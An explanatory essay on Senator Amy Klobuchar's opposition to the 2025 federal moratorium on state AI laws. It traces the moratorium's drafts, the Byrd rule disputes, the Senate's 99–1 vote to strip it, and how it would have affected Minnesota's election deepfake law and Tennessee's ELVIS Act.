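# Amy Klobuchar's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

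## What was the moratorium, and who wanted it?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A short provision in it would have stopped states, counties and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote this moratorium several times in June, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

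Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, opposed the moratorium. She pointed to state laws against unauthorised AI imitations of real people and against election deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that falsely show a candidate saying or doing something. She sat on the Commerce Committee, which drafted the Senate's versions of the moratorium, and was ranking member (the senior Democrat) on the Judiciary subcommittee that deals with privacy and technology.

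Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress often pairs preemption with a federal rule on the same subject, so that one standard replaces many, but the moratorium would have set state AI laws aside without putting a federal AI law in their place.

### Why a rule about state law became a condition on money

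An ordinary bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the majority bring a budget bill to a final vote and pass it with a simple majority. The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* explains that this gives every majority a reason to add policies to the bill that could not pass otherwise.

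The Byrd rule, named for Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, is meant to prevent that. A senator can object to any provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy aim, and the provision then needs 60 votes to stay in the bill. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether provisions comply with the rule. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a higher federal minimum wage did not, even though the Congressional Budget Office had estimated large budgetary effects.

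The Byrd rule makes an exception for provisions that are a necessary term or condition of some item of spending. The House version had a weak claim to that exception. It put the moratorium in a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI, and the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, thought it "strains credulity" to call ten years of preemption a necessary condition of that spending. A grant to the states fits the exception better, because a state can promise something in return for the money. A Commerce Committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change to a funding condition, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

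### From the House ban to the Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the first version. The Markup (2025) reported that his committee approved it in mid-May with the rest of its budget text, voting 30 to 24 on party lines. The full House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. It would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Shortly before the vote, the drafters added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House version did not threaten states with a loss of funds. It did not need to, because a company facing a state AI law could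 have invoked the federal ban against it in court.

On 5 June Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a second version. It kept the ten-year term and tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of more than $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Cruz's text added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. A state that enforced its AI laws could receive no further BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back grants it had already awarded.

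Cruz's committee described this as a condition that states could avoid by declining the money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the policy, disputed that in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, citing the bill's wording. The moratorium clause barred any "eligible entity" from enforcing AI laws and did not mention whether the state had taken any money. Every state is an eligible entity under the BEAD statute. The think tank's reading of this draft is hard to fault, since the funding clauses penalized states for breaking the ban without making the ban optional.

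Cruz published a rewrite on 25 June that corrected this. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected that the moratorium would endanger her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against unauthorised AI imitation of a person's voice or likeness. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a third version, which cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It exempted some kinds of state law, including those on online child safety and on a person's name, image and voice, as long as these laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The moratorium would bind only states that accepted part of the new $500 million.

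### The parliamentarian's rulings and the $42 billion

Accounts of the parliamentarian's decision give different dates, partly because she ruled twice. The first ruling became public on Saturday 21 June. MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025), which summarises a release from Senate Budget Committee Democrats, is time-stamped that evening, so the law firm Mintz is a day late in giving 22 June in *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*. By 26 June she had reopened her review and was calling for a rewrite, according to senators quoted in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). She cleared the provision again on Friday 27 June, and both parties confirmed the ruling that day. Cruz announced that the issue was settled, while the Democrats stressed that the provision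 complied only "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", in a release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

That proviso bore on the month's main factual dispute, which was how much money the moratorium put at risk. On 11 June, Klobuchar and the other Democrats on Cruz's committee wrote to him that it held the whole $42 billion program "hostage". Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake. Which claim is correct depends on the draft of the moratorium.

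The Democrats were right about the 5 June text, since both the bar on new money and the power to take money back covered the entire program. The 25 June rewrite left much of the problem in place because it still attached the condition to all amounts available under "this section", meaning the whole BEAD statute. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The federal government had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build the networks, and on her reading it could not do so until it certified that it was complying with the moratorium. Cruz's office answered that the government had already committed all the old BEAD money and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition reached only the new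 sum (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). That was a weak answer to the clause on taking money back, which "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion according to Bullock and Arnold (2025) in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI.

The text of the compromise, published as the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, ties the moratorium to the new $500 million by clause number. A state that took none of that money could keep both its AI laws and its broadband grant. But if a state took any of it and then enforced a forbidden law, the Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to that state. That phrase isn't limited to the new money, so the state would be risking its whole BEAD grant.

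Utah would have risked $317 million for a sum on the order of $8.5 million. The text set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk purchasing agreements. The remaining $475 million, divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, comes to about $8.5 million each.

States probably risked more than losing the grant. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that companies could enforce the moratorium themselves, by asking a federal court to declare that a state law did not bind them or by raising the moratorium as a defence when a state sued. They based this on how courts had treated similar wording in the federal law that deregulated airlines. They also thought this raised a new Byrd rule problem, because a right for outsiders to sue is hard to describe as a condition of a grant, and they believed the parliamentarian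 had not ruled on it.

Cantwell and Cruz still disagreed about whether states could be pressured into taking the new money. Cantwell argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had to approve each state's final broadband plan, could refuse approval until the state accepted some of it. Cruz's office said on 30 June that she was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The compromise text did not oblige any state to take the money, so Cantwell was predicting how Lutnick would use his leverage. Her prediction had some basis, because Lutnick had posted on 25 June that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a truly optional program could not do.

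### The case for a moratorium

Supporters pointed to the number of state bills. The Markup cited a count of nearly 600 draft AI bills in 45 states in 2025, made by the Transparency Coalition, a group that tracks and supports AI legislation. Because an AI product reaches users in every state, its developer may have to meet the strictest state's rules or build different versions for different places, and two states' rules may conflict. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, added the constitutional argument that commerce between states is Congress's responsibility and AI does not stop at state borders.

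Supporters usually called the differing state laws a "patchwork" and argued that they hurt small firms most. A start-up with ten employees may not be able to pay lawyers to follow 50 legislatures, as Microsoft or Meta can. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the cost of compliance "a complete barrier to entry" in endorsements that Cruz's staff gathered in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the moratorium's most prominent advocate in the House, made the same argument in response to the charge that the moratorium was a gift to large companies.

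Obernolte also made the best argument for setting aside state rules before Congress had written its own. States that have written their own rules become attached to them, he said, and then resist any federal law that would displace them. He blamed this for the failure of a federal privacy bill the year before. On this view, every year of state legislation adds to the number of people with something to lose from a national standard, so a moratorium has to come before the federal law.

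Supporters also argued that an American industry slowed by local rules would lose ground to a Chinese industry without them. Obernolte warned that China was "bent on establishing dominance" in AI. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce compared the US with Europe, which he said would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. Cruz instead used Europe as a warning, and his committee wrote in its talking points of states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation".

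Supporters denied that the moratorium would leave people unprotected. Obernolte said states could still use their ordinary laws against fraud and deception, provided those laws did not single out AI. Lawyers call these generally applicable laws. How far they would have covered deepfakes is a separate question.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks as supporters of the moratorium and described it as the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. But support was not unanimous. Vice President JD Vance said he could "go both ways", out of sympathy for Nashville's musicians, and Mintz reported that AI companies disagreed about putting broadband money at risk.

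The argument about a patchwork of state laws is serious, but it supported the House version much better than the later ones. The House's direct ban would have bound all 50 states. A voluntary condition would have bound only the states that took the money, and a state with ambitious AI laws, such as California or Colorado, could easily have avoided it by declining a few million dollars. The more closely the drafters followed the Byrd rule, the less the moratorium could do to prevent the patchwork. No version required Congress to write a national standard while the moratorium was in effect.

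### The opposition

State officials objected first. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter to Congress, dated 16 May according to a filing carried by Law360, before the House had voted. A letter from 260 state legislators followed on 3 June, led by Representative Brandon Guffey of South Carolina and Senator Liz Larson of South Dakota. On 27 June, the day of the second ruling, 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium from a bill they otherwise praised. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once President Trump's press secretary, led them. Of the three letters, the governors' probably mattered most to Republican senators, because nobody could attribute it to hostility to Trump or to the rest of the bill.

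Cantwell's office compiled a longer list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025). It included the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, along with the national association of insurance regulators and an opinion article from the AI company Anthropic. In Klobuchar's own state, Republican state senator Eric Lucero and Democratic state senator Erin Maye Quade both criticised the moratorium to the Minnesota Star Tribune, in an article that Government Technology republished as *State AI Regulation Ban Faces Bipartisan Resistance in Minnesota*. Lucero saw some sense in a national standard, as with interstate highways, but said that drivers can take the back roads, while nobody can opt out of AI.

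Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and would have voted no had she known. In the Senate, an amendment to remove the moratorium would need four Republican votes if every Democrat backed it. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) listed Josh Hawley of Missouri, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as likely to vote against the moratorium. Rand Paul of Kentucky had also criticised it as federal overreach. Blackburn's support was therefore important to Cruz. He still had her support when the Senate began its vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before final passage, on Monday 30 June, but she withdrew it late that evening.

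## What did Klobuchar say against it, and how did she vote?

Klobuchar made her clearest statement against the moratorium at a hearing on another subject on 21 May 2025, the day before the full House passed it. In June she signed a letter opposing the moratorium. She also cosponsored the amendment that removed it, and voted for that amendment on 1 July.

### The deepfakes hearing of 21 May

Blackburn, who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on which Klobuchar was the senior Democrat, had called the hearing to promote the NO FAKES Act. The bill, which they both sponsored, would give everyone a right over AI-generated imitations of their own voice and likeness. The moratorium was not on the agenda, but two witnesses raised it, according to *Transcript*, a record of the hearing published by Tech Policy Press (Lima-Strong, 2025). Christen Price, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation,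 said it would give AI companies a reason not to put safety first. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports called it "the wrong idea".

Klobuchar used her opening statement to celebrate the Take It Down Act, a federal law she had written with Cruz. President Trump had signed it on Monday of that week. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, praised the act as a model but told her that "it only goes so far". It does not cover a cloned voice in an advertisement or a scam call, and Klobuchar had examples of both. In a fake advertisement, the actress Jamie Lee Curtis seemed to endorse a dental product. In a scam call, someone posing as a Marine had asked the Marine's parents,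 one of whom was Klobuchar's state director, for money.

Klobuchar raised the moratorium in the last question of her first round, which she put to Price. She said she was "very concerned" about it after years of trying to pass laws of this kind. She named one state law, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and said that a moratorium "would stop all of that". In her staff's rough transcript, in the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar Opening Remarks and Questions at Judiciary Subcommittee on AI-Generated Deepfakes*, she moves from the moratorium to the ELVIS Act and "some of the other things" in a sentence she doesn't quite finish. "All of that" most naturally means the state laws, although it could also include the pressure for a federal law, which she had just described. Price answered that the moratorium would signal to AI companies that they could do as they liked in the meantime, and would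 keep states from adapting their laws to a fast-changing technology.

A few minutes later Blackburn said that Tennessee needed the ELVIS Act, and that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive". Klobuchar replied, "Excellent statement." Her reply shows her position better than her own question does. She endorsed Blackburn's objection to setting state laws aside before a federal law existed to replace them.

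In her opening statement that day, Klobuchar said she was always concerned about AI's effect on democracy but left that "for a different day and in a different committee", and she did not connect the moratorium with election deepfakes. She probably meant the Rules Committee, which handles election law and which she used to chair. Her office gave the moratorium little prominence afterwards. Its press release opened with passages about scams, artists and the NO FAKES Act, and the exchange with Price appeared only in the transcript underneath. She used the ELVIS Act as her example again in an article that December, which Capitol Releases reproduced.

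### The patchwork as a reason to pass a federal law

In her question to Price, Klobuchar also argued that the patchwork of state laws, which supporters of the moratorium saw as a harm to remove, puts pressure on companies to accept a federal law. A company that has to follow one rule in Tennessee and another in California has a reason to lobby for a single federal rule, or at least to stop blocking one. If Congress suspends the state laws first, the company loses that reason because it can operate without any AI-specific rules. On this view, a ten-year moratorium would have delayed a national standard.

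One witness, Suzana Carlos of YouTube, gave Klobuchar some support. She said the NO FAKES Act would simplify global operations for platforms like YouTube by removing the need for "a patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks". YouTube was backing the bill even though it would place new duties on the company. This is what one would expect if Klobuchar's argument is right, though it is only one company and one bill.

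The obvious reply is that the patchwork already existed and Congress had still failed to act. Privacy is the best example. At a hearing on privacy later in the summer, Klobuchar said that more than 20 states had stepped in, and there was still no comprehensive federal privacy law. The NO FAKES Act, which its sponsors first released as a draft in 2023, had not passed either. Klobuchar cited the Take It Down Act as a sign that Congress could move, but it doesn't help her argument much. She said the bill was stuck in the House until the first lady took it up, and did not mention companies wanting relief from state laws.

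On privacy, Klobuchar agreed that the patchwork was "a problem" in *Klobuchar Opening Remarks on Protecting Online Data*, published by her Senate office. But she recalled that many of the businesses now complaining about it had lobbied against a federal privacy law when she and others were trying to pass one. If she remembered this correctly, the companies changed their position as state laws multiplied, as her argument would lead us to expect. It would also lead us to expect a federal law, which had not followed. Obernolte explained this by saying that states defend the rules they have written. Both of them could be right, since the laws that make companies want a federal standard also give states something to protect from it. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the privacy example does not favour Klobuchar.

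But Congress's failure to act is a poor reason to suspend state laws. If Congress is unlikely to legislate, a moratorium leaves people without state or federal protection while it lasts. The reply therefore weakens Klobuchar's account of how federal laws get passed but strengthens her case against the moratorium. Blackburn relied on the same point when she asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

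### June 2025

There is little evidence of what Klobuchar said about the moratorium in June. On 11 June she signed the Commerce Committee Democrats' letter to Cruz about broadband money. On 28 June she spoke against the budget bill on the Senate floor. In the speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), she attacked the bill for taking health coverage from 16 million people and adding $4 trillion to the debt in order to cut taxes for the wealthy. She also warned of rural hospital closures and cuts to food assistance.

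Klobuchar is not known to have said in June or early July that the moratorium would override state laws on election deepfakes, though she may have said so to a Minnesota reporter or on social media. Her remarks on 21 May do not show her making this argument either. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republicans who broke with their party made a similar argument, warning that the moratorium would let realistic deepfake videos spread.

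### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Before the Blackburn–Cruz compromise fell apart, Cantwell and fellow Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts had filed an amendment to remove any moratorium from the bill. Cantwell said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*). The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, wrote to senators on 30 June urging them to support the amendment, number 2763, and warned that it would count their votes when rating them.

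The Senate removed the moratorium through a different amendment, number 2814, which Blackburn offered with Cantwell after abandoning her compromise with Cruz. Blackburn had said in May that there could be no moratorium until Congress passed a preemptive law, and she departed from that position for about a day when she agreed to the compromise.

The Senate took up the matter at about four in the morning on Tuesday 1 July. The compromise, amendment 2602, was still first on the list. Cruz called it up, explained what had happened and withdrew it. His speech is in the Congressional Record (2025), which prints the whole overnight session under 30 June. He said that Trump had called the agreement "terrific" and that it would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed outside interests for this, including the Chinese government, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the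 teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. He then proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, since many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

Klobuchar's vote on the moratorium was recorded only because Blackburn asked for a roll call instead of a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn thanked Cruz and said she regretted that they had not found a compromise that protected governors, state legislators and attorneys general. She said Congress had shown that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology". It had not passed an online privacy law or the NO FAKES Act, while the states had acted to protect children and performers. Nobody else spoke on the amendment. Its operative text, "Strike section 40012", removed both the moratorium and the new $500 million it was attached to.

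The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that voting began at 4:09 and the result came at 4:24. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on roll call 363, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. Since all 100 senators voted, Klobuchar and Cruz must both have voted yes. Tillis was a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, so his vote is unlikely to reflect indifference about digital replicas.

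Klobuchar also became a cosponsor of the amendment at Blackburn's request, together with Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Democrat Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to a separate page of the Congressional Record (2025) for the same session. The entry doesn't include a time, so she may have joined before or after the vote.

### What her yes vote shows

Cruz wrote the Senate's moratorium and voted to delete it, so a yes vote does not by itself show that a senator opposed the policy. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien quote the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who observed that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Dozens of Republicans probably voted to delete it because they could see that it would lose without Blackburn and they had little to gain from going on record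 for it. They are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI regulation in those hours. Cruz had already conceded when he proposed the voice vote.

The vote was also on a narrower question than the 99-1 margin suggests. Cruz had withdrawn the five-year compromise, so the Senate voted only on whether to strike the ten-year moratorium. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to the moratorium's risk to broadband grants as well as to the loss of their states' AI laws. A yes vote did not commit senators to leaving AI to the states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell as saying afterwards that the result would let Congress work on "a new federal framework".

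Klobuchar's roll-call vote adds little to what she had said in May and signed in June. Her cosponsorship is somewhat better evidence of her opposition, because most of the 99 senators who voted the same way did not cosponsor. Her opposition probably mattered more before the vote than during it, because Democrats were united and Cruz could therefore lose few Republican votes.

### Her vote on the whole bill

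The Senate passed the budget bill just after noon the same day, 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Susan Collins of Maine, Rand Paul and Tillis were the only Republicans to vote no, so the tie means that every Democrat, including Klobuchar, also voted no. Half an hour earlier, the Senate had rejected, 55 to 45, an amendment from Klobuchar and Mark Kelly of Arizona on how the bill's changes to food assistance would take effect.

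*Klobuchar Statement on Senate Passage of the Big Beautiful Betrayal*, published by her office, did not mention AI. She said the bill would add $4 trillion to the debt, take health care from millions of people, raise grocery prices for 40 million, close rural hospitals and nursing homes, and make mortgages more expensive. She urged the House to reject it. The Senate had removed the moratorium more than seven hours earlier, which was an obvious reason to leave it out. But the statement covered much the same ground as her floor speech on 28 June, when the moratorium was still in the bill. Although she opposed the moratorium, she fought the budget bill mainly over health care, debt and food.

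## Would the moratorium have stopped state laws on election deepfakes and digital replicas?

The moratorium would have stopped some of these laws, but probably fewer than Klobuchar's remark in May implied. Whether it stopped a particular law would have depended on the law's wording and on which version of the moratorium Congress enacted. The House version would almost certainly have let Minnesota keep prosecuting people under its election deepfake law. That was less certain under the Senate versions, and the compromise put one part of the ELVIS Act at risk. Some other states' election laws were more exposed than Minnesota's because they relied on civil penalties or named AI directly.

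### Minnesota's election deepfake law and the ELVIS Act

Minnesota passed its election deepfake law in 2023 and amended it in 2024. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, the current text, makes it a crime to share a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The sharer must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard the possibility. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and once absentee voting has started for a primary or general election. The maximum penalty is usually 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, but rises to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years. A convicted candidate for state or local office forfeits the nomination or the office. Prosecutors, the depicted person and an injured candidate can also ask a court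 to stop the sharing.

The statute covers recordings and images "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" them, if making them depended substantially on "technical means" and not on a human impersonator. It does not mention AI, so a skilled edit made without AI can also break the law.

Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024), known as the ELVIS Act, took effect in July 2024 and works mainly through civil suits. It amended a 1984 law on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the use of their identity, and gives everyone a property right in their voice, including simulations of it. A singer or their record company can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised imitation. They can also sue the distributor of a tool whose primary purpose is "the production of a particular, identifiable individual's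 photograph, voice, or likeness", if the distributor knows that the use is unauthorised. News, comment, satire and parody are exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them. Unauthorised use is also a misdemeanor under the amended law (Right of Publicity Roadmap, 2024).

The ELVIS Act does not mention AI either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that the voice right could cover any unauthorised use of a voice, but thought the clause on tools "squarely targeted" the people behind AI models and platforms. The firm quoted a broader version of that clause than the one enacted. The enacted clause fits a program built to imitate one singer better than it fits a general voice generator.

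### How many states had such laws

Half the states had election deepfake laws when the House committee took up the moratorium in May 2025. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counted Montana as the 25th, and only five states had acted before 2024. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* (2026) counted 28 states in January 2026, and Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* added Maryland later that year.

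There does not seem to be a similar national count for digital replica laws. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, gave Tennessee, Illinois and Utah as examples. Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025) counted 47 states with deepfake laws in mid-2025, but that total includes every kind of deepfake law, such as those on sexual images.

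Kuckuk (2025), in slides for Vermont's legislature, listed Minnesota and Texas as states that ban deepfakes for a period before an election. Other states require a disclosure, and Cantwell's memo described laws of this kind. In Washington, a candidate can sue over an altered video that lacks a disclosure. Arizona imposes a civil penalty. Montana requires a statement that the material "has been significantly edited by artificial intelligence", so its law, unlike Minnesota's, explicitly mentions AI.

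### Does a law on deepfakes regulate AI?

Every version of the moratorium covered only laws regulating AI models and systems. Minnesota's deepfake law punishes a person for sharing a video. No version defined "regulating", so it is unclear whether the law also regulates the AI system that made the video.

Legislative tracking firm MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) observed in May that the House text did not address laws on the content that AI models produce. Many deepfake laws punish whoever spreads the content and place no requirements on the model's developer, so on this reading they would have survived. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, pointed out in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it said so clearly, which is another reason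 to read the moratorium narrowly. They acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies when a federal law contains an express ban, as this one did.

By late June, MultiState had reversed its view. Its *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* (2025) listed laws requiring disclaimers on political deepfakes and laws against unauthorised digital replicas among those that "seem likely to be prohibited". It did not explain the change.

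The May reading fits the words of the ban better, at least for Minnesota. But the drafters seem to have intended a broader ban, because the compromise specifically exempted laws on rights of publicity. Those laws mostly concern what people publish, so the exemption would have been largely unnecessary if the ban never covered laws on AI's output. A court could have accepted either reading. The ELVIS Act's clause on tools is a simpler case, because it restricts software directly and would have needed an exemption.

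### The House version

The House text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), exempted any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". Violating Minnesota's deepfake ban is a crime, so the state could have kept prosecuting violations. It is less certain that the state could still have obtained court orders against deepfakes, because an injunction is not a criminal penalty, even when it enforces a provision that carries one.

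Klobuchar may not have known about this late addition when she spoke on 21 May.

The same exemption would have preserved prosecutions under the ELVIS Act, but a performer usually wants damages or an order to take the imitation down. The moratorium would probably have blocked private suits too, although it barred only states and local governments from enforcing their laws. Its text listed "civil liability" among the requirements that a state could not place on AI systems, which would make little sense if people could still sue under state AI laws.

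Civil suits under the ELVIS Act would therefore have depended on the exemption for generally applicable laws. The House version required such a law to treat AI "in the same manner" as other systems with comparable functions. The ELVIS Act appears to meet this requirement, since its clause on tools covers any "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology", whether or not it uses AI. According to Cantwell's memo, digital replica laws "could be preempted" because they "specifically call out AI". That description fits the laws in Illinois and Utah, which refer to generative AI, but not the ELVIS Act.

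A drafting error made all of this less certain. The House text joined its conditions for exemption with "and", so read literally, it exempted a generally applicable law only if the law's main purpose was also to help AI spread. Almost no consumer protection law would meet that condition. Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions as separate exemptions, as did MultiState, and a court would probably have done the same to avoid an absurd result. The Senate's first version repeated the error, but the compromise corrected it.

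### The Senate version of 5 June

The Senate's first version removed the exemption for criminal laws, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) noted. This would have hurt Minnesota's law more than Tennessee's. The bill text in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) still let states apply "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", to AI.

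Minnesota could have argued that its ban did not regulate AI, or that it was generally applicable. The first argument is better, because the statute's own definition treats a technical fake differently from a human impersonation. Cantwell's office relied on a similar distinction in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. It argued that the moratorium would block robocall laws because they treat automatic diallers differently from human callers and so are not generally applicable. If that is right, Minnesota's law has the same weakness. A defendant could also have cited the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), which describes deepfakes as the work of "tools powered by artificial intelligence", as evidence that the law targeted AI.

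Cantwell's office seems to have missed how much the deletion mattered. Her memo covered the 5 June text but still treated criminal deepfake laws as safe, listing only civil election laws among those affected. The office's later release on the compromise took the same position on election laws, but warned that criminal laws on intimate images were in danger. Under Cantwell's own broad reading of the ban, Minnesota's law also belonged on her list.

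On 26 June, the day after he published his rewrite of the moratorium, Cruz said that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act in Tennessee" (Privacy Daily, *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*). Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told the same outlet that she would probably side with Cruz if he was correct.

Cruz was probably correct that the moratorium would have spared the voice right, since that right applies to any medium and any method of imitation. But "in any way" was too strong, because the clause on tools does restrict AI software. That clause would have survived only if a court accepted that a law written with AI in mind was generally applicable because its wording was neutral.

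### The compromise and its burden test

The compromise seemed to settle the matter in Tennessee's favour. Its list of generally applicable laws included those on "rights of publicity" and on the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". The full text matches the passage that Cantwell's office quoted. The compromise did not mention election law or restore the exemption for criminal laws.

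The list was open-ended, since it began with "such as". Minnesota could have argued that its law also protects a person's image and voice, because the offence depends on the depicted person's lack of consent and that person can go to court. The argument is reasonable, but a defendant could reply that the law exists to protect elections, which the drafters had left off the list.

A law on the list still had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". If Tennessee had accepted the new broadband money and a singer had then sued the maker of a voice-cloning program, the company could have argued that the ELVIS Act burdened AI disproportionately, because AI programs make most of the convincing imitations and their makers would bear most of the liability. If the court had agreed, the exemption would not have applied and the moratorium would have blocked the claim.

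Bullock and Arnold thought this was the most likely outcome. They argued that the comma before the condition showed that it applied to the whole list, not just the last item, common law. They added that common law is general by nature and hardly needs such a condition, whereas a statute like the ELVIS Act "almost exclusively" targets AI. The privacy group EPIC (2025) likewise argued that laws against harms from AI burden AI disproportionately "by necessity". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the condition a loophole that affected "even the ELVIS Act".

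The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected this reading. It argued that the new list only spelled out what the moratorium already exempted. It also predicted that states would exploit the exemption to regulate AI under other names.

The disagreement is over what a "disproportionate" burden is measured against. If the burden on AI is compared with that on other technologies, the critics are right about the clause on tools, since few other technologies can clone a voice. But the text also refers to what is needed "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of the state law. This suggests weighing the burden against the law's aim, and a rule against unauthorised voice cloning can hardly achieve its aim without burdening voice cloners. Bullock and Arnold also overstated how narrowly the ELVIS Act targets AI, since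 most of it applies to imitations of any kind. The wording therefore favours the view that the voice right would have survived, but leaves the clause on tools in real doubt. Bullock and Arnold's prediction of a great deal of litigation was more convincing. That litigation would itself have weakened the law, because few performers can afford a long dispute over federal preemption before a court hears their claim.

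Opposition to the condition helped to end the compromise. Axios (2025) reported that the objections focused on this language in particular.

Under the compromise, unlike the House text and the 5 June text, Minnesota and Tennessee could have kept their laws in full by declining the new money, even if those laws failed the test.

| | House version (May) | Senate version (5 June) | Blackburn–Cruz compromise (29 June) |
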